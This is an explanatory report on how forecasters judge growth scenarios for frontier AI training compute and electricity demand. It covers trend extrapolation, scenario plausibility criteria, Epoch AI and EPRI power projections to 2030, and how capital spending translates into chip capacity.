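# How forecasters judge which growth scenarios for frontier AI training compute and energy are plausible

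## What is being forecast, and what does it mean to call a scenario plausible?

AI developers train their largest models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which run for months and draw as much electricity as a sizeable town. According to *Trends in AI*, an online dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, the computing used to train the largest language models has grown about ten-thousandfold since 2020. Forecasts for 2030 differ by factors of ten or more. Some of the difference arises because one forecaster means the largest single training run and another means every AI data centre in the world, but forecasters also disagree about which growth paths are credible.

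Research institutes, energy agencies and grid operators make these forecasts to inform different decisions. Institutes write mostly for policymakers and others who want to know how fast AI could advance. The US Energy Information Administration and the International Energy Agency project electricity demand for countries and for the world, and governments use the projections to set energy policy. Grid operators, who keep supply and demand in balance across a region, need to know years ahead how many power plants and lines the region will need. Customers run short of power if the forecast is too low and pay for unneeded plants if it is too high. The power industry also has reason to care about individual training runs, because the largest runs determine the size of the largest data centres, and a gigawatt of new demand in one place is hard to supply. *Scaling Intelligence*, a white paper by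 Epoch AI and EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, addresses this concern.

### The quantities

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP measure an amount of computation, whereas a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. A frontier training run is one of the largest of its time by compute.

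Take a run on 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that led the surge in AI computing in 2023. At its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second. No run keeps up the rated speed, since chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose that the run achieves 35% of it (its utilisation). The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Then:

100,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

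The inputs are round numbers, but the size is realistic. In Epoch AI's list of record-holding data centres, the Colossus 1 site in Memphis, Tennessee, had the capacity of 100,000 H100s in September 2024.

Power capacity is the most electricity a site can draw at one moment, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). Energy use is the electricity it consumes over a period, in gigawatt-hours (GWh) or terawatt-hours (TWh). Suppose the site peaks at 150 MW, which allows 1,500 watts per chip for the chip itself, its server, the network and the cooling. Over 100 days, the run uses at most 150 MW × 2,400 hours = 360,000 MWh, or 360 GWh. A site seldom draws its peak for that long, so the true figure would be lower. At an average of 80% of peak, it would be 288 GWh.

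Halving the number of chips and doubling the time leaves training compute at 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the ceiling on energy use at 360 GWh, but cuts the power capacity to 75 MW. Forecasting power from training compute therefore also requires assumptions about how long runs will last and about hardware energy efficiency, which is computing speed per watt. Epoch AI and EPRI do this explicitly, dividing the growth in training compute by the growth in efficiency and by the growth in run length to get the growth in power.

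Data centres hold many kinds of chip besides the H100, so forecasters add them up as H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing capacity. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) rates each chip by its highest listed speed in number formats of 8 bits or more. On that scale, Amazon's Trainium2 counts for about two-thirds of an H100, and some 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips come to about 460,000 H100e. Because the ratings use listed peak speeds, two chips with the same rating can perform quite differently in use. An H100 also runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in the 16-bit arithmetic of the example, so converting H100e back into training FLOP requires knowing which format the developer will train in.

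Power and H100-equivalents do not grow in proportion either. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 GW of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these figures into roughly 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100e. Power per H100e therefore fell from about 2,000 watts in 2023 to 1,500 in 2024 and 1,100 in 2025. The conversion assumes a mix of newer and older chips, so the falling ratio is not an independent measurement of efficiency. Still, a forecast that applied the 2023 ratio to the 2025 H100e total would give about 3.4 GW instead of 1.9 GW.

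Price-performance is the computing speed bought per dollar of hardware. You and colleagues put the price of an H100 above $20,000, so a dollar buys at most 5 × 10^10 FLOP per second, and the chips in the example cost at least $2 billion. Capital expenditure (capex), the money spent on long-lived assets, includes the chips, buildings and power equipment. Price-performance also depends on the buyer. You and colleagues cite an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. The chip has two-thirds the speed of an H100, which gives Amazon more than three times the price-performance. Amazon designs the chip itself, so it avoids the profit margin that Nvidia's customers pay.

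A single training run uses a small share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, so a run on 100,000 H100s would use about half of one per cent of them. Fewer chips were running than had been sold. If a chip takes a quarter of a year to go from sale to operation, about 16 million H100e were running, and if it takes two quarters, about 12 million were. The companies that own chips are also not always the ones that use them. OpenAI rents most of its computing from cloud companies. Google owned roughly a quarter of the world's total, but about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and advertising and recommendation systems take part of the rest.

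Final training runs make up less than half of the work AI chips do. Epoch AI and EPRI split AI's power demand about equally between training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users). Their figures for 2030 are 4 to 16 GW for the largest single training run and more than 100 GW for all AI worldwide, so confusing the two produces an error of roughly 6 to 25 times.

### "AI compute grows N times a year"

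The same confusion affects growth rates. A statement that AI compute grows several times a year may refer to the largest training runs, one company's capacity, the world's stock of chips, or chip sales. Epoch AI's dashboard shows training compute growing 5 times a year since 2020 and quarterly chip sales, measured in computing power, growing 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI's newsletter reports that OpenAI's capacity is growing about 4 times a year and that the world's stock tripled in 2025. If they held for four years, these rates would compound to factors of 625 for training runs, 256 for OpenAI's capacity, 81 for the stock and 39 for sales. Two forecasters who interpreted the same statement differently could therefore differ by a factor of 16 while agreeing on all the facts.

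If factories ship 10 million H100e in their first year and 10 million in their second, annual sales are flat but the stock of chips doubles. Computing capacity can therefore keep rising for years after spending on chips levels off. The compute used in a single training run can grow faster than the stock for a while, because a developer can train for longer, devote more of its own chips to the run or take a larger share of the world's supply. This can't continue indefinitely, because no run can use more chips than exist.

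Even for a single data centre, the growth rate depends on the unit of measurement. The record computing capacity of an AI data centre doubles every seven months, according to Epoch AI, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity doubles every ten months.

### Possible, feasible, plausible, probable

A scenario is a description of a path of future growth, and it need not include a probability. A forecast is a statement of what somebody expects, with a probability or a range. Much of the vocabulary for judging scenarios comes from scenario planning, which military and corporate planners developed from the 1950s onwards.

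Futurists often draw a cone that widens from the present into the future. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, divides the cone into nested classes of futures. Possible futures might happen, perhaps using knowledge nobody has yet, as with warp drive. Plausible futures could happen given what people now understand about physics and society. Probable futures are likely to happen, usually because of current trends, and they include a single projected future in which things continue as they are. Voros stresses that these are subjective judgements made in the present. The 1969 Moon landing was once classed as preposterous and moved inwards through most of the classes before it happened.

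This scheme leaves out feasibility. *The feasibility of climate action* (Jewell and Cherp, 2023) defines the feasible as what is "do-able under realistic assumptions" and uses the example of Anna, who may cross a lake, to distinguish it from the plausible and the probable. It is plausible that Anna crosses if she gets a boat and learns to sail. The feasible case adds evidence about means, because she already has a boat and is learning to sail. She will probably cross soon if she can sail the boat and also has a motive, such as needing something from the other shore.

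A 16 GW training run in 2030, for example, is possible if nothing in physics forbids it. It is feasible if chip factories, power suppliers, builders and investors could deliver it, whether or not any company would choose to pay for it. It is probable only if some company is also likely to pay for it. Calling the run plausible is a weaker claim than calling it probable. It means the run is credible enough, by the forecaster's stated criteria, to stay in the set of scenarios.

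Jewell and Cherp treat feasible scenarios as a subset of plausible ones, because a plausible scenario needs only consistent assumptions, while a feasible one also needs evidence for them. Forecasters of AI computing relate the two more loosely, often using feasibility as one of several tests of plausibility. They drop a scenario that has been shown to be infeasible, but may well keep one that nobody has checked. Jewell and Cherp also insist on asking for whom something is feasible. For example, a five-year wait for a grid connection is a fixed limit for the company in the queue, but partly a choice for a regulator who can shorten the queue.

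Forecasters do not always distinguish "likely", "plausible" and "feasible", or say which sense they intend. Epoch AI and EPRI write that the largest training runs will "likely" draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030, that more than 100 GW for all AI is "plausible", and that it is not certain whether the growth in power for training is "feasible". Their white paper does not model limits on power supply in detail, so "likely" there means likely if trends in compute, efficiency and run length go roughly as they expect. Without that condition, the first and third statements would be hard to reconcile, because an infeasible outcome cannot be likely.

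The scenario literature has not settled what plausibility requires. Wiek and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, consider a scenario plausible enough when it holds enough evidence to count as "occurrable". They turned this into a set of indications, which they illustrated on scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. *Understanding “plausibility”*, a paper on foresight for new technologies, reports no consensus on what the term means or how to apply it. It distinguishes between using plausibility to limit the set of futures and using it to help people think about futures they would otherwise have ignored. A strict test helps limit the set but may well make it harder to explore those neglected futures.

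A 2025 set of AI scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, shows how much judgement goes into narrowing the range of possible futures. CFG chose nine yes-or-no questions about the future of AI, which allow 512 combinations of answers. It discarded the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and aimed to group the rest into about ten typical scenarios. For example, it left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. The remaining scenarios are therefore not the complete set of plausible ones, though CFG is open about this choice and about the subjectivity of such judgements.

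### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

Herman Kahn, who began writing scenarios of nuclear war at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, did not assign them probabilities. Neither did Pierre Wack, who made the method famous at the oil company Shell in the 1970s and called probability analysis, along with other mechanical methods, "an enemy to thinking". *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) sets out their followers' case against using probabilities. They argue that a number gives a scenario false precision, and that managers who see one scenario marked "most likely" plan for it and neglect the others, although the least likely may hold the greatest threat. They also argue that forecasts extend trends and miss breaks in them, and that a team can usually agree that a scenario is plausible but rarely on its probability. One could add that probabilities must sum to one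 over a complete list of outcomes, which would have to include futures nobody has imagined. Exploratory energy scenarios follow the same tradition. *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios?!* (Schmidt-Scheele, 2020) notes that they offer a set of plausible pathways and do not claim to present the most probable one.

Millett, by contrast, argues for assigning probabilities to scenarios, as he had done in most of the more than 100 scenario projects he had worked on. In his experience, people do not treat scenarios equally even when told to. They tend to favour the ones that fit the company's habits and hopes, and assigning probabilities forces them to consider likely scenarios they would rather ignore. It also makes them state their reasons, which colleagues can then criticise, and gives them a definite estimate to revise when new information arrives. He recommends probabilities only where there is time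 for the analysis and the organisation is comfortable with them.

Omitting probabilities also leaves readers to assume their own. *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013), a workshop background note from the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making, observes that many users ignore the cautions attached to a projected path and treat it as a prediction, especially when it comes from a major energy agency. People who do state probabilities can be overconfident. The same note describes laboratory studies in which people gave ranges that should have contained the right answer half the time but did so only 20 to 40% of the time. Such overconfidence is a reason to widen ranges rather than withhold them.

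The note also describes only one objection to probabilities as strictly correct, which is that any single path through time has a probability of zero because there are infinitely many possible paths. A range of paths can have a probability above zero, so it makes sense to ask how likely AI power demand is to end up between two values in 2030. Using ranges also largely answers the worry about unimagined futures, at least for quantities like power or training compute. "Below 4 GW", "4 to 16 GW" and "above 16 GW" cover every outcome for the largest training run, including outcomes that come about in ways nobody foresaw. Wack's reluctance is easier to defend for stories about politics and technology, where we have no such complete set of categories. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, likewise reject the demand to choose between plausibility and probability,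 and propose that planners combine them in different ways.

### The criteria in use

With or without probabilities, forecasters of AI compute and energy judge a growth path by some mixture of six criteria:

- It continues past trends, or its maker can explain the break.
- It fits the money that companies have committed or could raise.
- It fits the physical supply of chips, electricity and construction, including the lead time between deciding to build computing capacity and having it run.
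- Its parts are consistent with one another, so that, for instance, its largest training run does not need more chips than its world total contains.
- Independent methods, such as a count of chips sold and a count of data-centre power, lead to similar figures.
- Experts who examine its assumptions find it credible.

Some forecasters drop a scenario that fails a criterion, and others keep it but give it less weight. The choice matters because a scenario can do well on one criterion and poorly on another. For example, the lower end of Epoch AI and EPRI's range for the power demand of the largest training run in 2030 fits both the past trend and the multi-gigawatt data centres that companies have already announced. The upper end, 16 GW, depends on more than this. Training runs have been getting longer, and many already exceed 100 days, so developers may soon be reluctant to lengthen them much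 further. To keep compute growing at the old rate, they would then have to buy chips and power faster than before, which would move the forecast towards 16 GW. But they might instead accept slower growth in compute, which would lower the forecast.

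## How are past trends turned into fast and slow scenarios?

To judge whether a growth path continues past trends, forecasters first have to measure the trends. For training compute they usually do this by log-linear extrapolation. They plot the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date, fit a straight line and extend the line into the future. The line has the equation

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

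where C is training compute in FLOP and t is time in years. Compute then grows by a factor of g = 10^b every year. A slope of b = 0.7, for instance, means growth of about 5 times a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The forecast for n years ahead is today's compute multiplied by g^n.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 model, released in mid-2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the compute used in the largest run grew 4.2 times a year from then, it would reach about 6.5 × 10^29 FLOP by mid-2030, or about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP if it grew 5 times a year.

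The simplest way to get a slow and a fast scenario is to use the low and high ends of the statistical uncertainty in the trend's slope. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI estimated this uncertainty by bootstrapping. It redrew its list of models at random, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and fitted the line again. It did this 1,000 times and reported the middle 90% of the slopes. For the largest models since 2018, it found that training compute grew 4.2 times a year, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9. Over five years, the ends of that range compound to factors of about 600 and 2,800.

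### Which models, and since when?

That range depends on several choices the forecaster made before fitting the line. One is which models count as frontier models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts a model if it was among the top ten by training compute when it came out. The exact cut-off hardly matters, since Epoch AI found growth of 5.2 to 5.4 times a year since 2010 for any cut-off between the top five and the top 20. The kind of definition matters more. An older one, which selected models well above the average of their two-year period, gives 3.7 times a year on the same data.

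The measured growth rate also depends on the start year. Growth in the top ten averaged 5.3 times a year from 2010 to May 2024, but a line that bends around 2018 fits the data much better than a straight one, and growth after the bend was only 4.2 times a year. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the computing available, so developers could grow quickly by using more of it, but that beyond about 10^22 FLOP they needed dedicated clusters and better hardware. The date of the bend is uncertain by almost three years.

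Two DeepMind models that played the board game Go, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, strongly affect the estimated growth rate because they used far more compute than other models of their time. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards, lowering the recent rate from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI left them out because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data, which was unusual for machine learning. That decision is reasonable, though perhaps less clearly so now that developers are putting more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task.

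Over five years, growth of 3.3, 4.2 and 5.3 times a year compounds to factors of about 390, 1,300 and 4,200. Two forecasters who use the same database and definition of a frontier model could therefore produce 2030 projections that differ by a factor of about ten, only because they chose different start years and disagreed on whether to include two Go programs.

Using only the latest data to avoid the problem makes the slope very uncertain, because a short period contains few models. For notable models (a wider group that includes highly cited, record-setting and widely used ones) released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI found growth of 4.4 times a year, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 11.8. That range is too wide to rule out any seriously proposed scenario.

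Missing data also affect the slope. Epoch AI had compute estimates for 333 notable models from 2010 to May 2024, but many other models were missing, and not at random. Kumar and Manning noticed in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that the database held few small models from 2024, because Epoch AI adds models some months after their release. They fitted their trends only to 2017–2023. Including 2024 would have made that year's typical model look larger than it was.

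Missing data can also make the parts of compute growth inconsistent with the total. Epoch AI estimated that, among frontier models since 2018, the speed of each chip grew 1.41 times a year, the number of chips 1.69 times and the length of training runs 1.53 times. Multiplied together, these should equal the growth in compute, but they come to only 3.6 times a year, against a directly measured 4.2. The figures differ because developers disclose the number of chips for some models and the length of the run for others, so each trend comes from a different set of models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3 times a year.

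### Why the published rates differ

| Growth per year | What is growing | Period | Factor over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 times | Compute of notable models (Epoch AI) | 2010 to May 2024 | 1,200 |
| 4.2 times | Compute of the top ten models of any kind (Epoch AI) | 2018 to May 2024 | 1,300 |
| 5 times | Compute of the top five language models (Epoch AI) | since 2020 | 3,100 |
| 6.3 times | Total compute of all notable models released in a year (Kumar and Manning) | 2017 to 2023 | 9,900 |
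| 9.5 times | Compute of notable language models (Epoch AI) | June 2017 to May 2024 | 77,000 |

The highest rate, 9.5 times a year, reflects a period when language models were catching up with other kinds of models. They were small in 2017, and developers scaled them up quickly until they matched the largest models of any other kind around 2020. Epoch AI found that growth in the top ten language models then slowed to about 5 times a year. Extending the 9.5 rate would mean assuming that language models can keep growing as fast as they did while catching up, even though they are now among the largest models.

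The rates of 4.2 and 5 may well reflect the same underlying growth, since the range for the first, 3.6 to 4.9, overlaps with Epoch AI's 90% range of 4 to 6 for the second. The first rate includes image-recognition and other systems, which made up much of the frontier in 2018, while the second covers only language models and includes more recent data. It is reasonable to use 4.2 for a slow scenario and 5 for a faster one, as long as nobody treats them as the slowest and fastest growth possible.

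The 6.3 figure is the growth in the total compute of all notable models released in a year. This total can grow faster than the compute of the largest model if more developers train large models. In Kumar and Manning's data, GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, accounted for 46% of that year's total, but the largest model of 2022 accounted for only 15%. Using the 6.3 figure for the largest training run would therefore overstate its growth whenever its share of the total is falling.

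### Blending a fast and a slow rate

A forecaster can average two growth rates instead of keeping them as separate scenarios. Kumar and Manning did this to forecast how many models would exceed legal compute thresholds, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act. They needed a growth rate for total AI compute, which they then divided between training and other work, and among models of different sizes.

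They had two candidates. The first was the historical 6.3, which they could apply to all AI computing only by assuming that training's share of it had stayed roughly constant. The second was 3.4, from a forecast that Romeo Dean made for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Dean expected the number of AI chips to grow 1.35 times a year, their efficiency 1.65 times, and the share of this computing that AI work actually uses 1.5 times, which multiply to about 3.4. Kumar and Manning trusted this more detailed analysis more, and gave it three times the weight:

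0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1

They call the weighting subjective and also ran their model with other weightings. The table shows what each weighting implies, along with their median forecasts for the number of models above two thresholds at the end of 2028.

| Weight on the historical 6.3 | Blended growth per year | Growth in AI computing over four years | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^27 FLOP |
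|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7 times | 190-fold | 150 | 15 |
| 25% (their choice) | 4.1 times | 290-fold | 165 | 27 |
| One third | 4.4 times | 360-fold | 178 | 30 |
| 50% | 4.9 times | 550-fold | 195 | 41 |

Moving from the first weighting to the last raises the number of models above 10^25 FLOP by 30% but nearly triples the number above 10^27. By 2028 the lower threshold is far below the frontier, so many models pass it even if growth is slow. Only the largest models pass the higher threshold, so the number above 10^27 depends heavily on how fast compute grows. The subjective choice of weighting therefore matters much less to a regulator using the 10^25 threshold than to someone planning for the largest models.

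Averaging the rates also produces a middle path that neither source of evidence supports. Suppose the weights are probabilities, with a 75% chance of 3.4-fold annual growth and a 25% chance of 6.3-fold. Over four years, these rates compound to about 130-fold and 1,600-fold. Expected growth is then about 490-fold, much more than the 290-fold that the blended rate gives. The most likely outcome, 130-fold, is much lower than both.

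Kumar and Manning add random variation to the blended rate, with a standard deviation of 0.5. But the rate of 6.3 that the database recorded for 2017–2023 is more than four standard deviations above the blended rate of 4.1, so their simulation will almost never produce growth that fast. If 3.4 and 6.3 are both credible enough to average, I think a forecast should allow for either. Running the model separately at each rate would do that.

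### From compute to power

In EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), Epoch AI's researchers forecast the power of the largest run by dividing growth in compute by two other trends:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

With round historical figures, this gives growth of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) ≈ 2.27 times a year. The researchers found a similar rate, 2.2 times a year, when they directly measured the power of training clusters since 2018.

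For the years to 2030, they chose a range for each factor:

- Training compute grows 4.2 times a year, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9, as it has since 2018.
- Energy efficiency grows 1.33 to 1.52 times a year. The lower figure is the average of two historical estimates, 1.26 for a broad set of chips and 1.40 for nine widely used AI chips. The higher one adds a single doubling, spread over five years, from a switch to training in 8-bit arithmetic.
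- Run length grows 1.1 to 1.2 times a year, down from 1.26 to 1.5 in the past, because developers in a fast-moving field have reason not to let runs get much longer.

The researchers then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each factor, calculates the growth in power, and repeats this many times. The median result was growth of 2.6 times a year, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9. Setting all three factors to their most or least favourable values would give a wider range, about 2.0 to 3.3, but the simulation rarely draws three extreme values together.

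Readers can reproduce the result by hand if they treat each range as a 90% interval of a log-normal distribution, the kind the researchers used. Almost four-fifths of the variance in this calculation comes from training compute, so uncertainty about how fast compute grows widens the forecast more than disagreements about chip efficiency or 8-bit training do.

EPRI's forecast starts at about 100 MW in early 2025 and reaches 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Over 4.75 years, 100 MW grows to 4.2 GW at 2.2 times a year and to 15.7 GW at 2.9 times a year. The white paper's methods appendix starts instead from a trendline value of about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. Five full years of growth at the same rates give 4.1 and 16.4 GW, so the two descriptions agree. The median growth rate gives about 9.5 GW.

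The researchers also chose where to start the forecast. They fitted a line to the top five models and raised it to approximate the largest run of each period, because a line through the record-holders alone would rest on very few models. This keeps a single unusual run from skewing the forecast, but the forecast then starts at roughly half the power of the actual record. The largest run at the time, for Grok 3, drew about 150 MW, and five years of growth from that figure would give 8 to 31 GW.

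EPRI also reports a dataset that points to slower growth, in which the power capacity of leading AI supercomputers has grown by a factor of 1.95 a year. Some of these machines serve scientific research and have little to do with frontier AI, so the figure does not directly measure its growth in power capacity. Five years of growth at that rate from 80 MW would give about 2.3 GW, well below the published range.

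### When the factors affect one another

The simulation draws the three factors independently, but the researchers caution that the factors may be related. In particular, developers who stop lengthening their training runs may buy chips faster or accept slower growth in compute.

If annual growth in training run length slows from a factor of 1.26 to 1.1 while efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, the effect on power depends on how developers respond. If they keep quadrupling compute each year, power must grow by a factor of 2.6 a year instead of 2.27. If they don't change their purchasing plans, power keeps growing by a factor of 2.27 a year and compute growth slows to a factor of about 3.5. After five years, the first case requires about twice as much power as the second, even though run length changes by the same amount in both.

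The forecast assumes the first case, which is the main reason it mostly lies above the historical trend. Epoch AI's figures for frontier models imply that developers would have to increase the number of chips in a run 2.2 to 2.4 times a year, instead of 1.7, to make up for the slower growth in run length. The top of the range is the least convincing because it combines fast growth in compute with slow growth in run length. EPRI calls it debatable whether compute would keep growing 4 times a year under those conditions.

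Efficiency raises a similar problem. The formula treats more efficient chips as a way to save power, but a developer short of power could use them to train a larger model with the same power. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic also makes each chip faster, so it may increase training compute instead of saving power.

The researchers defend the method by arguing that compute growth has been stable through many changes in the industry. They add that developers can't scale up instantly when better chips arrive, because larger runs also need more data and preliminary experiments. They also present the historical growth of 2.2 times a year as a separate, more conservative forecast, which doesn't depend on how the factors interact. This forecast seems the better choice for a central scenario, and the faster growth can be kept as a scenario in which developers decide to compensate for shorter runs.

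### When the trend breaks

The range of 3.6 to 4.9 for compute growth reflects how precisely past data determine the slope, assuming the slope stays the same. Adding more models from the same period would narrow the range but wouldn't help predict whether growth will slow in 2028.

Past trends have changed by more than such ranges allowed. Using only frontier models released before June 2020, Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew 6.9 times a year, with a 90% range of 5.9 to 8.0. It later estimated growth of 4.2 times a year for the period since 2018, which is below that range. Epoch AI also reports that growth in chip sales, measured in computing power, fell more abruptly, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5 times a year now.

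EPRI acknowledges that growth of 4 times a year must slow eventually, "almost certainly by the 2030s". The 2030 estimate depends heavily on when that happens. For example, if power for the largest run grows 2.6 times a year from 80 MW for three years, and then 1.5 times a year for two, it reaches about 3.2 GW in 2030. That is below the published range, even though growth followed the median path until 2028.

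To account for a possible break in the trend, a forecaster can add scenarios with breaks at different dates, or give some probability to a lower growth rate from a certain year onwards. Both require a judgement about how likely a break is and how large it would be, which a fitted line can't provide. Widening the range is less informative because it doesn't distinguish a slowdown next year from one in 2029.

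### The gap in the data since 2025

The trend is hardest to measure in the most recent period, where a break in it would matter most. Developers of closed models, which are available only through the developer's service, have largely stopped disclosing enough information to estimate training compute. For instance, a 2026 Epoch AI table of models lists no training compute for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

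In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the record had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4's release in mid-2025, it would have passed 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either developers have done much larger runs without revealing their size, or growth has slowed. The record grew by a factor of about 4.3 a year from GPT-3 in May 2020, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, to Grok 4. If nobody had exceeded Grok 4 by September 2026, the average since GPT-3 would fall to about 3.2 a year.

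Some evidence suggests that growth in training compute has slowed at OpenAI. Epoch AI judged that the final training run of GPT-5 used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, released earlier in 2025. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that such a run would take at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 and needed many of them to serve users and run experiments. OpenAI had also found that it could improve models more cheaply through post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of data.

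This may have been only a pause. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5, and You expected no new initial training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. Even 2027 would be later than the trend implies, since growth of 5 times a year from Grok 4 would have reached 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2025. The comparison is imperfect because You's forecast covered only initial training, and enough post-training could bring a model's total past 10^27 FLOP earlier.

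With so little information on individual models, forecasters can turn to developers' total computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. These estimates are more current than the data on training runs and put an upper limit on the size of a run, but they can't show how much of its capacity a developer devotes to one model. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more total compute than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller.

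## How do spending and revenue enter the judgement?

Developers now disclose little about their models, but the listed companies that buy most of the chips still have to report their spending to shareholders. Forecasters use these reports to estimate how much computing capacity the companies will get for their money, and to judge whether anyone could keep paying at the rate a scenario requires.

### From dollars to computing capacity

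The computing capacity that a buyer adds in a year is a product:

new capacity = capex × share of capex spent on chips × price-performance

If the share of capital spending that goes to chips stays constant, new capacity grows at the growth rate of capital spending multiplied by that of chip performance per dollar. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the hyperscalers (giant cloud and internet companies such as Amazon and Google) were raising capital spending by about 70% a year. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying these gives growth of 1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5 times a year, which matches the measured growth in chip sales since 2024. This is only a weak check, because the price-performance and sales figures probably use much of the same data.

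The price-performance figure also depends on the period measured. Over a longer history, Epoch AI puts the improvement at about 30% a year, which would lower growth in new capacity to 2.2 times a year. After four years, new capacity would differ by a factor of 1.7 between the two growth rates. Price-performance barely improved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a trend fitted to a few years may mostly reflect one product launch.

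The share of spending that goes to chips can also change. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that chip prices leave out the substantial cost of servers, networks and buildings. In the third quarter of 2026, Google put about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending into servers and networking, and the rest into data centres. A company that spends more on buildings one year adds less computing capacity that year but has more room for chips later.

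Chips bought now start running some months later. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that it took only weeks. A constant lag doesn't change how fast the number of running chips grows, but if the lag gets longer, that growth slows even if sales stay on trend.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training a frontier model (2024 study) | 2.4 times | 2016 to 2023 |
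| Cost of training a frontier model (current figure) | 3.5 times | as of November 2026 |
| Hyperscalers' capex | 1.7 times | as of May 2026 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | since 2023 |
| Computing capacity of chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | since 2024 |

The first row comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), in which Cottier, Rahman and colleagues studied 41 models that had been among the ten largest of their time. The other rows are more recent figures from Epoch AI. The current 3.5 fits the other trends, since dividing the growth in training compute, 5 times a year, by 1.49 gives 3.4. It doesn't necessarily mean that cost growth has accelerated since 2023, because the earlier estimate depends on which models are included. Cottier and colleagues had to estimate the cost of Google's own chips, called TPUs, and when they left out models trained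 on them, their estimate of growth rose to about 3 times a year.

Projections of training costs depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. Cottier and colleagues started from $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023 and projected a $1 billion training run by the start of 2027. If costs instead grew by a factor of 3.5 a year from the same starting point, a run would cost nearly $5 billion by then.

Both figures are amortised costs, which count only the value that chips lose during the training run. Buying GPT-4's hardware outright cost about $800 million, 20 times the amortised cost. The amortised cost is the right figure for judging whether a model earns back what it cost, but which developers can raise the money depends on the purchase price.

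### Which spending evidence is firmest?

Evidence of spending deserves more weight the harder it would be for the spender to back out. Chips already delivered are the firmest evidence, because somebody has bought them and will want to use them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with the capacity of 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. This is strong evidence of the level of supply. It is weak evidence of how fast supply will grow, since doubling every quarter would mean growing 16-fold a year.

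Owners of sites under construction have spent part of the money but can still delay the rest, and a building provides no compute until chips are installed. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five data centre projects for Anthropic, for which project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of capacity, or about $11 billion per gigawatt. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy TPU systems that draw a little over 1 GW. On these figures, the building accounts for only about a quarter of the borrowing that a working data centre needs.

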